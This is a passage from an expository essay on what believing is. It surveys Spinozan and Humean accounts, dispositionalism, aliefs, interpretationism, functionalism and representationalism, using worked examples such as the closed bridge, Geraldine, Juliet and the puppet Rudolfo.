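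The first experiment can also be explained without assuming that anyone believed anything. Perhaps the tone just makes people forget some of the labels. Later they recognise "A monishna is a star", can't recall whether it was true, and guess that it was, because most of the sentences people meet are true. They would then be right about the true sentences and wrong about the false ones, which is the pattern Gilbert and his colleagues found.

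Street and Richardson (2015), in *Descartes Versus Spinoza*, tested something close to this. When participants had to decide one way or the other, as in earlier studies, they leaned towards "true" early on, which is what a Spinozan would expect. When they could say they were unsure, the leaning went away. It looks as if many participants had suspended judgment all along and had no way to say so.

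Hasson, Simmons and Todorov (2005), in *Believe It or Not*, found another weakness. Learning that a monishna isn't a star leaves you with almost nothing to remember, whereas if you learn that it's false that your neighbour owns a television, you find out something about him. When they used statements that were informative when false, interrupting people no longer made them take the false ones for true. A Spinozan could answer that people reject such statements more quickly, and so finish before the interruption. That may be right, but it is harder to show that acceptance came first if rejection can happen so easily.

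The philosopher Eric Mandelbaum defends the Spinozan view in *Thinking Is Believing* (2014), partly by pointing to other things it would explain. For example, people often keep believing what an experimenter told them about themselves after the experimenter admits making it up. The theory predicts that beliefs will be easy to get and hard to lose. But the participants had good reason to trust the experimenter at first, so a Cartesian would also expect them to have believed what they heard. The studies therefore show that rejecting a belief is difficult, but not that the participants would have believed the claim without a reason.

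A more recent replication counts against the general claim. In *Plausibility Matters*, Vorms, Harris and colleagues (2022) repeated the made-up language experiment with a registered plan and added sentences that were implausible on their face. The bias towards "true" didn't extend to these sentences, which interrupted participants tended to treat as false. If acceptance came before any evaluation, plausibility shouldn't have mattered at that stage.

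On balance, the evidence favours a weaker view than Spinoza's. People usually believe what they're told if it sounds reasonable and they have no reason to doubt it, and doubting it can take attention they can't spare. That fits Ruth, who believed the man. But Sam could have decided that the man was joking without first believing him, even briefly.

### Hearing it again

Repetition has a more reliable effect. In *Frequency and the Conference of Referential Validity*, Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino (1977) asked students to rate how likely plausible statements were to be true. The students did this three times, two weeks apart, and some statements appeared each time. Their ratings of the repeated statements rose, whether the statements were true or false, but their ratings of the new ones didn't. *The Truth About the Truth* (Dechêne and colleagues, 2010) pooled the later studies and found a medium-sized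 effect. The effect occurs even when people know enough to recognize that a statement is false.

The students had learned nothing new about the statements except that they had seen them before, but they still moved some way towards believing them. This fits Hume's view that people get many of their opinions from repetition alone.

The details fit Hume less well, because he thought the repetition had to be very long. Hassan and Barber (2021), in *The Effects of Repetition Frequency on the Illusory Truth Effect*, repeated statements up to 27 times and found that the second exposure raised perceived truth the most, while later exposures added less and less. The usual explanation is that people find a statement easier to take in when they have met it before, and they treat this ease as a sign of truth. This explanation doesn't involve lively ideas. Someone who reads three times that a certain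 lake is the deepest in its country needn't picture it more brightly the third time. Ease of thought is closer to the steadiness that Loeb finds in Hume than to brightness.

Most of these changes are also small. A student whose rating rises by half a point may have no opinion either before or after. Hume blamed education for opinions that people could hardly give up, and a few weeks of experiments can't reproduce the effect of years of childhood teaching.

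### What causes a belief and what a belief is

Even if vivid images always made people believe what they pictured, it wouldn't follow that a belief is a vivid image. Sunlight causes sunburn, but a sunburn isn't sunlight, and it lasts after the person goes indoors. A child might come to believe in a monster by picturing it, and still believe in it the next day while thinking about lunch.

Vividness and belief are different things, because a memory can stay vivid after a person stops believing that the event happened. Dudek and Polczyk describe such memories, which psychologists call non-believed memories. A man may clearly remember falling off a pier when he was six, and then learn from his parents that it happened to his brother. He may still remember the fall as vividly as before but no longer believe that it happened to him.

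The same caution applies to Spinoza's view. If everyone believed each statement as soon as they understood it, we'd know when belief begins, but we'd still have to ask what a reader of a false crime report loses when she rejects it. Gilbert and his colleagues couldn't observe this directly. They counted her as believing the report if she later called it true or recommended a longer prison term because of it.

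## Is believing a matter of how one is disposed to act and feel?

A child who believes in a monster needn't be picturing it at lunchtime, and Ruth isn't thinking about the bridge while she eats. Perhaps their beliefs consist in what they would do if the matter came up. The child would refuse to go upstairs alone, and Ruth would object if her sister proposed driving home over the bridge. Philosophers call this view dispositionalism.

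Alexander Bain gave an early version of this view when he defined belief as "that upon which a man is prepared to act". He thought that belief concerns things still out of reach. Someone looking at the sun has no need to believe in it, but someone indoors may believe that they could see it by going outside. According to Engel (2005), Charles Sanders Peirce took his definition of belief from Bain. Peirce had heard a friend urge the importance of Bain's definition at a discussion club, and came to think pragmatism was hardly more than a corollary of it.

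In the 1930s the Cambridge philosopher R. B. Braithwaite proposed that a person believes a proposition when they entertain it and are disposed to act as if it were true. This fits the petrol station well. Ruth and Sam both entertain the closure, but only Ruth is disposed to act as if the bridge were closed. It doesn't fit lunch, when Ruth isn't entertaining anything about bridges. If we drop Braithwaite's first condition, we get a simpler analysis that covers standing beliefs too:

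To believe that *p* is to be disposed to act as if *p*.

Gilbert Ryle gave a longer list of dispositions. In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), a skater who believes that the ice is thin tells herself and others so and draws conclusions from it, but she is also prone "to skate warily, to shudder, to dwell in imagination on possible disasters". An onlooker couldn't see her imagining disasters, so the list includes more than observable behaviour, although philosophers usually remember Ryle for trying to reduce the mind to behaviour. In *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, Schwitzgebel (2000) claims him, "perhaps a bit optimistically", as the first advocate of the broader view described below.

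Ruth Barcan Marcus, the best-known later defender of the traditional view, thought philosophers paid too much attention to what believers say. *Some Revisionary Proposals About Belief and Believing* starts from points she thought most philosophers accept, such as that people can acquire and abandon beliefs, and that beliefs explain actions only together with desires, needs and circumstances. She held that we believe possible states of affairs, such as a bridge being closed, rather than sentences. On her view, assenting to a sentence is only one thing a believer may do, and a person can sincerely assent to a sentence without believing what it describes.

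*The Status of Delusion in the Light of Marcus's Revisionary Proposals* (2013) applies Marcus's view to psychiatry. It recommends asking whether the patient really believes what she says, rather than whether delusions are beliefs. If she says that the nurses are poisoning her food and then eats it, Marcus's view gives us a reason to doubt that she believes it. Marcus also argued, less plausibly, that nobody can believe anything impossible, though a schoolboy certainly seems able to believe that seven eights are fifty-four. Richard (2013), in *Marcus on Belief and Belief in the Impossible*, is sympathetic to her account of what we believe but doesn't endorse her arguments about impossibility.

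### Umbrellas and secret opinions

The simple analysis easily accounts for some cases that were hard for Hume, such as beliefs people keep while asleep and beliefs about things they can't picture.

The words "as if" cause a difficulty, because people who share a belief can act differently. Suppose two people believe that it will rain. One takes an umbrella, and the other, who likes getting wet, leaves hers at home. Roderick Chisholm used this sort of case in the 1950s to argue that no belief leads to particular behaviour by itself. Someone who believes it will rain takes an umbrella if she also wants to stay dry and believes that umbrellas keep the rain off, so a definition of her belief has to mention a desire and another belief. Defining those by behaviour would mean mentioning still more beliefs and desires, and we would never reach a definition that mentions only behaviour.

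One response is to accept that beliefs and desires come together. Robert Stalnaker held that a person believes that *p* when they tend to do what would get them what they want, provided that *p* and the rest of their beliefs are true. Both walkers meet this condition, because leaving the umbrella at home is a good way to get wet if it rains. Stalnaker defined desire in a parallel way, by what a person would tend to bring about if their beliefs were true. So his definition explains what "as if" means, but it can't tell us what somebody believes until we know something about what they want. (Some philosophers have tried to define all these states at once by their functional roles.)

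People can also act as if something were true without believing it. If someone pays Sam a thousand pounds to behave as though the bridge were closed, he may turn round, ring the hotel to cancel and warn other drivers, while still thinking that the man at the petrol station was joking. A dispositionalist can correctly reply that Sam would stop behaving this way without the money. But this reply explains his behaviour partly by what he wants, as Chisholm said we would have to.

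The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the opposite case, a man in Moscow in 1937 who believes that Stalin's purges are wrong but keeps quiet about it. He may even applaud at meetings. We could say that he is disposed to condemn the purges if it becomes safe. But suppose he has a neighbour who sincerely approves of them and takes all her opinions from the newspapers. If the government fell and the newspapers denounced the purges, she and the man would both condemn them, but only he believes now that they are wrong. What a person would say after a great change may show only what the change would lead them to believe.

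Other beliefs have almost no connection with what people do. The encyclopedia's example is an American who never travels and believes there is at least one church in Nice. She might say so if somebody asked, but it is hard to think of much else she would do because of it.

### Schwitzgebel's broader list

Schwitzgebel answers these objections by counting more dispositions and giving up the attempt to eliminate other mental states. He thinks that we associate each belief with a cluster of dispositions, which he calls its stereotype. For the belief that there is beer in the fridge, the cluster includes three kinds:

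- *dispositions to behave*, such as going to the fridge when one wants a beer, or offering one to a thirsty guest;
- *dispositions to have experiences*, such as feeling surprised at finding no beer, or saying silently to oneself that there is some;
- *dispositions to enter other mental states*, such as concluding that there is beer in the house.

To believe that there is beer in the fridge is to match this stereotype closely enough in the respects that matter. No single disposition is necessary or sufficient. Schwitzgebel compares having a belief to being hot-tempered, which involves dispositions such as getting angry at small provocations and being slow to cool down. Someone can be hot-tempered and still behave well in front of a judge.

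Schwitzgebel also allows excuses for departing from the stereotype. Joe may not offer a guest any of his beer because he is stingy, or may not mention it because speaking would set off a bomb. These failures don't count against his having the belief, because they are confined to special circumstances. He will still think about his beer when the guest has gone. But if Joe understands the question and sincerely denies having any beer, we should expect him to depart from the stereotype in many other ways too, and it is natural to say he doesn't realise the beer is there. Schwitzgebel doesn't think anyone can list all the excuses in advance. He points out that we accept the generalisation that Los Angeles traffic slows at about five on weekdays, although it fails on holidays and would fail in a freak snowstorm.

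This view deals well with the man in Moscow. He silently condemns the purges and feels disgust when he reads about them, while his neighbour does neither. The American would infer that Nice has at least one building, and might be surprised to read that it has no churches.

Schwitzgebel grants Chisholm's point. He answers that mentioning other beliefs and desires is circular only if we are trying to get rid of all such talk, whereas he is trying to say when a person has a given belief. This is a fair answer, but it makes his account less informative. The stereotype for believing that there is beer in the fridge includes surprise at finding the fridge empty but not, say, a craving for cheese, presumably because someone who believed that there was beer would be surprised to find none. We seem to use our understanding of the belief to decide which dispositions to include.

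### Somewhere between believing and not believing

Schwitzgebel's main argument for his account is that it handles people who only partly fit the stereotype for a belief. In his example, Geraldine's teenage son smokes marijuana. She sincerely denies it over lunch with a friend, and deplores the friend's parenting because his daughter takes drugs. But she is suspicious when her son comes home late with bloodshot eyes, and in some moods she tells her therapist that she thinks he smokes. Schwitzgebel asks what she believes while she is busy at work and not thinking about her son.

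Geraldine is sometimes quite sure that her son smokes and at other times quite sure that he doesn't, so it would be wrong to say that she is 60 per cent confident. Someone who is unsure about an election, by contrast, tends to be unsure whenever the question comes up. Schwitzgebel answers that once we have described what Geraldine is disposed to do, feel and infer, there is nothing left to find out. Whether to call this a belief depends on why we are asking. If we want to know what she will say at lunch, we can say that she believes her son doesn't smoke, but this would mislead someone who wanted to know how she will react when he comes in at two in the morning.

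*Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* (Schwitzgebel 2008) centres on cases with more moral weight. Suppose that Juliet, a white university lecturer, has studied the evidence and says with complete sincerity that people of all races are equally intelligent. She defends this view in arguments and feels sure of it whenever she considers it. She concludes that she can't predict how good a student's essay will be from his race. But when a black student makes a clever remark in class, she is more surprised than she would be if a white student had made it. She takes longer to notice that he is one of her best students, and she tends to attribute his good marks to hard work.

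Juliet's assertions, inferences and feeling of certainty all belong to the stereotype for believing in equality, but her surprise and her quick impressions of students don't. The usual excuses don't apply, since nobody is threatening her and she isn't hiding anything. She also teaches every week, so the lapses aren't confined to unusual situations. Schwitzgebel concludes that it isn't quite right to say either that such a person believes in equality or that she fails to believe in it.

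Juliet's judgment that the races are equal is an event, but he thinks that believing it is a matter of her whole pattern of life, which a judgment may change only briefly. He therefore suggests that there are no occurrent beliefs, only occurrent judgments, and that many of our most important moral beliefs change gradually and with effort. This is a helpful way to describe Juliet, because she plainly has work left to do after she has made up her mind. It is less natural for Ruth, whose judgment at the petrol station seems to have settled the matter immediately.

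### Aliefs

Juliet may instead believe in equality and have reactions that come from something other than belief. Gendler (2008), in *Alief and Belief*, introduces such a state with the example of the Skywalk, a glass walkway that sticks out over the Grand Canyon. Visitors know that it will hold them, but many tremble when they step onto it. Gendler notes that the example is a variation on an old philosophical problem about precipices. Hume's version, in the *Treatise*, is a man who hangs from a high tower in an iron cage and can't stop trembling, although he knows that the iron is solid.

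Gendler calls the state behind the trembling an *alief*. An alief links a way of representing something, a feeling and an impulse to act. Something in the person's surroundings or mind triggers all three together. On the Skywalk, the alief's content would be something like "A long way down! Frightening! Get back!" Aliefs produce responses directly, without having to combine with desires as beliefs do. Gendler considers them more primitive than belief or imagination.

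The Skywalk example favors Gendler's view. The visitors chose to walk out over the canyon, so their deliberate actions fit the belief that the glass is safe, and only their reactions don't. More evidence about the strength of the glass wouldn't stop the trembling. Many philosophers think that beliefs must respond to evidence, and Helton, in *The Revisability View of Belief*, lists Gendler among them. On this view, a state that doesn't respond to evidence at all is a poor candidate for a belief.

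Juliet's surprise is less clearly like this. It may fade if she teaches many excellent black students over several years, as we would expect if it came from a belief she was slowly revising. It also affects how she explains a student's marks, which is more complicated than flinching. And it isn't obvious that we should go by her words to decide what she believes and give her reactions a separate name. *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief* questions the idea that only states involved in speech and conscious thought are intelligent enough to be beliefs. Schwitzgebel's description seems to fit Juliet better, though Gendler's works well for the frightened visitor.

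### Believing as feeling convinced

Declan Smithies thinks that Juliet does believe in equality, because she feels convinced of it. In *Belief as a Feeling of Conviction*, he holds that to believe something is to feel convinced of it or to be disposed to feel convinced of it. So Ruth believes that the bridge is closed when she feels convinced at the petrol station, and she still believes it over lunch because she would feel convinced if she thought about it.

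This view keeps Hume's idea that we can feel the difference between believing something and merely thinking of it. It also repairs a weakness in Hume's theory, which could not easily account for Ruth having a belief while her mind was on the wedding. Smithies doesn't require believed ideas to be bright or picturable. But unlike Hume, he holds that a feeling of conviction is a belief even when it has none of the usual effects on a person's passions and actions.

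Smithies starts from the standards we apply to beliefs. A person's beliefs ought to fit what they perceive, fit with one another, and guide their actions sensibly given what they want. David Lewis identified beliefs by their typical causes and effects, but he allowed for a madman whose beliefs have wildly abnormal ones. In Lewis's view, the madman can share our beliefs if he has the kind of state that plays the normal role in other members of his species. Smithies objects that we can also imagine a mad Martian who is the only one of its kind, so there are no normal Martians to compare it with. He thinks this Martian could still feel convinced of things, and that we could still call it irrational for ignoring those convictions.

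He treats Juliet in much the same way. We can criticise her for failing to live up to her belief in equality only if she has that belief. But this is not a strong reason to reject Schwitzgebel's description, because he can also criticise her for reacting in ways that conflict with what she judges to be true, whether or not that judgment amounts to a belief.

The harder question is what makes a feeling of conviction a conviction *about the bridge*. A driver might say he feels sure that the bridge is closed, yet draw no conclusions from this, not be surprised to see cars crossing it, and drive onto it himself. We might well doubt that he understands his words. Schwitzgebel similarly says that people sometimes feel assent to a sentence they don't really understand. So even if a feeling is part of believing, some of the other dispositions may be needed to determine what the feeling is about.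 Smithies could reply that this concerns how thoughts get their content, and that conviction still separates the believed thoughts from the rest. That reply is reasonable, but it leaves a large part of the explanation of belief to some other theory.

### Does something else explain the dispositions?

Two pairs of critics argue that Schwitzgebel has mistaken the effects of beliefs for the beliefs themselves. Moore and Botterill (2023), in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, argue that Chisholm's point still applies to the broader list. Socrates believed the cup contained enough hemlock to kill him, and he drank it. Someone who believes it is 6.30 in the morning may leap out of bed to catch a train or go back to sleep, and the belief will lead to different behaviour again at an airport or on a battlefield. Moore and Botterill think the beer example is persuasive only because so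 many people like beer and offer it to guests. Someone who abhors alcohol might react to the same belief by throwing the bottles out.

They add that many beliefs, such as the belief that Napoleon died on St Helena, have hardly any regular connection with ordinary desires. At most, someone who believes it will say so if they want to be informative. In their view, defining beliefs by typical reactions is like defining the distance between two places by how long the journey takes on various kinds of transport. The distance helps to determine those times but is distinct from them.

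Schwitzgebel's earlier paper suggests part of a reply. Feelings and inferences vary less with a person's desires than actions do. A woman who believes that it is 6.30 in the morning will be surprised to hear the midday news, whether she wants to sleep or catch a train. Someone who believes that Napoleon died on St Helena will infer that he didn't die in Paris, and will be puzzled by a plaque in Paris marking the room where he died. So these beliefs do have recognisable stereotypes. But the inferences depend on other beliefs, such as the belief that St Helena isn't in Paris, and Moore and Botterill can still ask what enables one piece of information to combine with so many others.

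Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017) argue in *Against dispositionalism* that beliefs involve representations stored in the mind, and that cases of partial belief look mysterious only because we haven't asked how a person stores and retrieves these representations. Someone who can't recall an old friend's name but recognises it on a list has probably stored it but has trouble retrieving it. In other cases, a person stores conflicting information in separate places. Lewis once believed that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east to west, that the railway nearby ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. He could use any of these beliefs when he needed it without noticing that they couldn't all be true.

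On this view, Geraldine believes both that her son smokes and that he doesn't. Talk about other people's children brings both beliefs to mind, which makes her uncomfortable, and she relieves the discomfort by being hard on her friend. Schwitzgebel has asked whether saying that someone believes both a proposition and its negation adds anything but confusion. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum answer that we learn something from it about how the mind is organised.

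They also cite an old experiment with playing cards. People told to make a pile of the spades and clubs were quicker and made fewer mistakes than people told to make a pile of the cards that were neither diamonds nor hearts. Both groups had to pick out the same cards. The natural explanation is that they represented the task differently, and that the negations took extra effort to handle. A dispositionalist can say that the second group was disposed to sort slowly, but this only restates the result.

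Mill had objected to Bain in the same way, and the objection is strong as a point about explanation, but it doesn't show that a belief *is* the stored representation. Schwitzgebel could accept that representations produce our dispositions and still hold that we have beliefs because of the dispositions, much as a person is hot-tempered because of how he reacts, whatever in his brain makes him react like that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an imaginary alien, Rudolfo, who arrives in the United States and becomes a tax lawyer, a football fan and an activist for the Democratic Party. It seems natural to say that Rudolfo believes tax returns are due on 15 April, even though we have no idea what is inside his head.

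The two sides also partly agree about Geraldine and Juliet. Moore and Botterill accept that there may be no clear answer to what such a person really believes, but they think an account of stored information can explain why and a list of dispositions can't.

### The interpreter's point of view

Interpretationists also judge Rudolfo by his behaviour. They ask whether attributing beliefs and desires to him would help make sense of him as a whole, and they don't match him against a separate stereotype for each belief.

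Daniel Dennett distinguished three ways of predicting what something will do. From the *physical stance*, we use the laws of nature, as when we predict the curved path of a diver's fall from her mass and speed without knowing anything about her mind. From the *design stance*, we assume that something will work as it is supposed to. We know that the heart supplies the muscles with blood, so we can predict that a jogger's pulse will rise on a hill. From the *intentional stance*, we attribute beliefs and desires to someone and expect them to act rationally. If Heddy believes that a hurricane may be coming and wants to protect her house, we can predict that she will board up the windows and stock up on food, which we could not feasibly work out from the physics of her body.

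For Dennett, having beliefs just is behaving in ways that are hard to predict from the physical and design stances but fairly easy to predict from the intentional stance. Heddy believes that a hurricane may be coming if attributing that belief to her, along with other beliefs, captures the pattern in what she does. Dennett accepted that a sufficiently complicated chess computer would also have beliefs, such as the belief that its opponent won't sacrifice a rook for a pawn. This makes his view important for language models, though many people would see its attributing beliefs to a chess computer as a reason to reject it.

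Donald Davidson's interpreter has a harder job, because she doesn't know the language of the person she is interpreting. Suppose a stranger says the same word whenever it starts to rain. The interpreter may guess that it means "rain", but only because she assumes that he has noticed the rain and believes that it is raining. She has to work out what he means and what he believes together, and she can't begin unless she assumes he is fairly rational and largely right about his surroundings. Davidson held that a being has beliefs if an interpreter could in principle work out its meanings and beliefs in this way. The chess computer would fail this test, since its moves are hardly a language, and a dog would apparently fail it too.

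Dennett and Davidson accepted that two interpretations of a person's actions may fit equally well. A driver who turns back before a bridge may believe that it is closed and want to reach the coast, or believe that it is open and want to avoid the coast. Further observation will usually show which is correct. But if two incompatible interpretations fit everything the person does and would do, both philosophers held that there may be no fact about which is correct.

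Critics object that attributing a belief can be useful even when there is no belief. For example, saying that the satnav thinks the car is on the old road is useful because it explains why it keeps announcing a left turn into a field. Dennett might answer that an engineer could predict the announcements without saying that the satnav thinks anything. But then whether something has beliefs seems to depend on how much the predictor knows. Heddy would still have beliefs even if a scientist could calculate all her movements from physics.

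Dennett's better answer is that the pattern in Heddy's behaviour exists whether or not anyone uses it to make predictions. The scientist who ignored it would miss the fact that Heddy would have protected her house in much the same way if the plywood had been in a different shop. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares beliefs on this view to the equator: it is true that the equator runs through the Congo, even though there is no line on the ground there.

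Even a real pattern may not be enough, though. Suppose Rudolfo turns out to be a puppet, and a crew on the spacecraft has been choosing all his words and movements by radio. The pattern in his behaviour is just as rich as before, and attributing beliefs to him has worked for years. Most people would now say that the crew had the beliefs about tax returns and the puppet had none. Dennett could point out that the predictions will fail as soon as someone jams the radio, and that an interpreter who considers the whole system will attribute the beliefs to the crew. But this reply requires the interpreter to know how the behaviour is produced, and she could have watched Rudolfo at work for years without learning that.

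## Is believing having an inner representation with a certain role?

The case of Rudolfo the puppet suggests that whether someone believes something depends partly on how their behaviour comes about. Functionalists agree, and they hold that a state is a belief because of what typically causes it and what it typically causes, whatever it is made of.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses hard drives as an example. They may be made of plastic or steel and use magnetic tape or lasers, but they are all hard drives because of what they do for a computer. Ruth's belief that the bridge is closed is presumably a state of her brain, but on this view a Martian with something quite different in its head could believe it too.

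The encyclopedia lists four causal links that philosophers often include in the role of belief:

- *Perception causes belief.* If Ruth drives on and looks at the barrier in good light, she will normally come to believe that it is there.
- *Inference causes belief.* Suppose Ruth believes that the bridge is closed, and that if it is closed the ferry will be full. If she thinks about both, she will normally come to believe that the ferry will be full, unless she was already committed to denying it.
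- *Belief and desire cause intention.* Ruth believes that turning round will get her to the coast, and she wants to get there. Unless some contrary desire is stronger, she will intend to turn round.
- *Belief causes assertion.* If her sister asks about the road, and Ruth has no reason to hide anything, she will say that the bridge is closed.

These links are only tendencies. The man in Moscow believes that the purges are wrong, but fear keeps him from saying so. Together, though, the links distinguish belief from other attitudes. For example, seeing a barrier normally makes people believe that there is one, but it doesn't make them want one.

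Dispositionalists define a belief by what it leads to, so their theory looks like functionalism without the links from perception and inference. (Ryle would have objected, since he didn't think a disposition causes the behaviour that shows it.) Functionalists can also explain the puppet simply, because the states that tax forms cause, and that go on to cause the right filings, are in the crew's heads.

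### Defining belief and desire together

Chisholm's umbrella example showed that we can't define a belief by behaviour without mentioning desires. In *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications* (1972), Lewis accepted this and defined beliefs and desires together. He used a general method for defining the new terms that a theory introduces, which he had adapted from Frank Ramsey and defended in *How to Define Theoretical Terms* (1970).

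He explained the method with a detective story. A detective tells the guests at a country house that X, Y and Z conspired to murder Mr Body. X was once Body's partner in the gold fields of Uganda, Y set a time bomb in the attic, X gave Z the lead pipe in the billiard room, and so on. The guests have never heard of X, Y or Z, but they can follow the story, because the detective could just as well have begun, "There are three people such that the first was once Body's partner...". The story gives all three names their meanings together, so if the guests learn that it is true of Plum, Peacock and Mustard, and of no other three people, they must conclude that X is Plum, Y is Peacock and Z is Mustard.

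The same can be done with a very small theory of the mind:

1. Rain in front of a person's open eyes causes the belief that it is raining.
2. A soaking causes the desire to stay dry.
3. The belief causes the person to answer "Yes" when someone asks whether it is raining.
4. The belief and the desire together, but neither of them alone, cause the person to take an umbrella when going out.

Now replace "the belief that it is raining" with *x* and "the desire to stay dry" with *y*, and say that there are two such states. If *R* is rain in front of the eyes, *S* a soaking, *A* the answer "Yes", *U* taking an umbrella, and the arrow means "causes", the result is

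∃*x* ∃*y* (*R* → *x*, *S* → *y*, *x* → *A*, *x* with *y* → *U*).

Philosophers call this the theory's Ramsey sentence, and it contains no mental words. It gives us two definitions. A person *believes that it is raining* if there are two states related in this way and the person is in *x*. A person *wants to stay dry* if there are two such states and the person is in *y*. (Lewis also required that only one pair of states fit the theory.)

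The definitions mention a second inner state without describing it as a desire or a belief, so they aren't circular. They also give the right result for the walker who likes getting wet. She is in *x* but not in *y*, so she leaves her umbrella at home. She still believes that it is raining, because *x* would make her take the umbrella if she were also in *y*.

Lewis's full theory would contain all the platitudes that everyone knows about how mental states, sensations and behaviour affect each other, though only most of them would need to be true. He suggested that belief is a single state that relates people to propositions, much as temperature relates objects to numbers. This avoids needing a separate definition for every belief, when there are as many beliefs as there are propositions to believe. Lewis admitted that nobody ever introduced words like "belief" the way the detective introduced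 "X", but he claimed that they mean what they would have meant if somebody had.

The small theory is too easy to satisfy, since an engineer could build an umbrella stand that met its conditions. In *Troubles with Functionalism*, Block makes this point about a similar definition of pain, which a machine with artificial skin, a movable brow and a recorded "Ouch" could satisfy without feeling anything. Adding more platitudes would rule out such gadgets, but Block doubts that it would rule out everything it should. He imagines a body that looks like yours, with a crowd of little men in its head. Lights show them the signals from the sense organs, buttons move the limbs, and a card on the wall shows which state the system is in. Each man follows one simple rule, such as "if the card shows G and light 17 comes on, press button 191 and change the card to M". Together their rules reproduce the causal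 pattern in you.

Most people find it hard to accept that this crowd could be in pain, but it is less clear whether it could have beliefs. Rudolfo's crew knew about tax returns, which gave us an easy reason to say that the beliefs were theirs and not his. None of the little men knows anything about tax, so any belief here that the return is due in April belongs to the whole system. A functionalist can accept that more comfortably than a pain belonging to the whole system.

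### Should common sense or psychology fix the role?

Lewis took the roles of mental states from common sense. Other functionalists, including Jerry Fodor, take them from scientific psychology, a view called psychofunctionalism. In one of Fodor's examples, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on functionalism, a psychologist might explain forgetting by supposing that memory traces decay and that stress affects the decay. Whatever brain process behaves this way is then the decay of a memory trace, even though common sense has no such concept. Psychofunctionalists will also drop a state that common sense accepts, such as buyer's regret, if scientists find no evidence for it.

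The choice affects who can have beliefs. In 1959 Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith had students spend an hour on dull tasks, then paid some of them $1 and others $20 to tell the next student that the tasks were fun. The students who got $1 later rated the tasks as more enjoyable than the students who got $20 did. Festinger thought that people find conflicts among their beliefs unpleasant and relieve the discomfort by changing one of the beliefs. The students who got $20 had a good excuse for lying, so they had less discomfort to relieve. If this is generally how human beliefs work, a psychofunctionalist might include it in the role that a state must play to be a belief. A Martian who perceived, reasoned and acted as we do, but wasn't bothered by contradictions, would then have no beliefs.

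Block calls a theory chauvinist if it denies mental states to creatures that have them, and liberal if it attributes them to things that don't. Many psychofunctionalists accept that only creatures psychologically similar to us share our mental states. This seems too strict for belief, since it is more natural to say that the Martian has beliefs but treats them differently than we do. Psychologists can discover a great deal about how human beliefs work, but not all of it has to be part of what a belief is.

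### Sentences and maps in the head

Functionalism leaves open what sort of inner state plays the role of belief. Representationalists hold that in central cases this state is a representation with the same content as the belief. Many philosophers combine the two views, holding that the representation determines *what* Ruth believes and that the way she uses it makes it a belief rather than a hope. The combined view keeps Frege's distinction between content and judgment but doesn't require a special act of judging.

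Fodor thought that these representations are sentences in an innate "language of thought", which nobody hears or reads. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a robot that stores a sentence of machine language meaning that the chemical formula for water is H₂O. When somebody asks what water is composed of, the robot finds the sentence, combines it with others and produces an answer. Fodor thought that we work in much the same way. Philosophers say that such a sentence is in a person's "belief box" if it is available for reasoning and planning in the way beliefs are, whether or not there is a literal box in the head. If the sentence is in the "desire box" instead, the person wants it to be true.

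Fodor's main evidence was that thoughts seem to have parts that people can rearrange. Someone who can think that the ancient Chinese philosopher Mengzi repudiated his rival Gaozi can normally also think that Gaozi repudiated Mengzi. People can also think new thoughts, such as that river bottoms are usually not made of blue beads. Inner sentences would explain both abilities. Such sentences can also include "not" and "if", so this theory has no special difficulty with Sydney's belief that there is no beer in the fridge.

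But some of our representations may be more like maps, whose parts can also be rearranged. Suppose Ruth learns that the bridge is five kilometres further north than she thought. If she has an inner map, moving the bridge on it immediately changes its distance from the hotel and its direction from the petrol station. If she has a list of sentences, she must work out each change separately. But sentences make it easier to explain how Lewis could have had inconsistent beliefs about Nassau Street, since a single map can't show them all. A sentence can also say that there are some lakes east of the mountain without specifying how many, which is hard to do on a map. Neither format suits every belief, so people may well use both.

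Pautz, in *An Argument Against Fodorian Inner Sentence Theories of Belief and Desire*, notes that Fodor said little about what puts a sentence in the belief box. Fodor and Ernest Lepore tentatively suggested that beliefs are states that combine with desires to produce behaviour in roughly the way a theory of rational choice describes. A chimpanzee that fishes for termites with a stick seems to have such states.

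Pautz thinks the condition gives the wrong result in an imagined case. An early human, without language, gets cheese for pressing a button when two chips look different in colour. She sees a red chip and a green chip, believes that they look different, and presses. On the next trial, a momentary fault puts two wrong sentences in her belief box, "The colours are the same" and "If I press when the colours are the same, I will get cheese". The errors cancel out, so she presses the button as before, and the chips look just as different to her. If inner sentences keep their usual meanings, she now believes that red and green look the same, which Pautz finds absurd. Fodor's followers could set stricter conditions for a sentence to count as being in the belief box, but then she would briefly lose her belief that the colours look different, which Pautz thinks is just as wrong.

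He concludes that belief depends on experience and dispositions, as Schwitzgebel holds, and not on inner sentences. A functionalist could instead say that the replacement sentence may have the old one's meaning, since it now has the old one's causes and effects. Fodor couldn't say this, because he held that an inner sentence keeps its meaning when its use briefly goes wrong. So the example is a problem for Fodor's combination of views, but it doesn't show that believers can do without representations.

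### What makes an inner state represent something?

Fred Dretske and Ruth Millikan tried to explain how an inner state can be about anything by asking what the state is for. Some marine bacteria contain tiny magnets. In the northern hemisphere, the Earth's magnetic field points downward as well as north, so the magnets guide the bacteria away from surface water, where the oxygen is toxic to them. Roughly, Dretske holds that an organism represents that *p* when one of its parts has the function of being in a certain state only if *p*, and is in that state. This allows for mistakes. If someone moves the bacteria to the southern hemisphere, their magnets lead them up into the oxygen, but the function of the magnets is still to indicate safe water.

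Dretske didn't think bacteria have beliefs. He thought a believer needs many such systems, working together to guide behaviour and partly acquired through learning. He regarded exactly how many it needs, and how complex they must be, as largely a matter of terminology.

"Function" means something different here from what it means in "functionalism". A functional role is a pattern of present causes and effects, while a state's function in Dretske's and Millikan's sense depends at least partly on its history, such as what evolution or learning selected it to do. Two states could therefore have the same role but different functions. Suppose an exact copy of Ruth came into existence by accident at the petrol station. The copy never heard the man's warning, but she would say that the bridge was closed and turn the car round. If her inner states need a history to represent anything, she doesn't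 yet believe anything about the bridge.

That is hard to accept. Some functionalists avoid it by holding that a state's present role determines what it represents. Others allow history to count among a state's "typical" causes, which would probably leave the copy without beliefs. History helps explain why a bacterium's magnet represents safe water rather than just magnetic north, since the magnet's present causes and effects fit both descriptions. A person's beliefs have many more connections with each other and with the world, so history may be less necessary to settle what they are about.

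### Beliefs that nobody has stored

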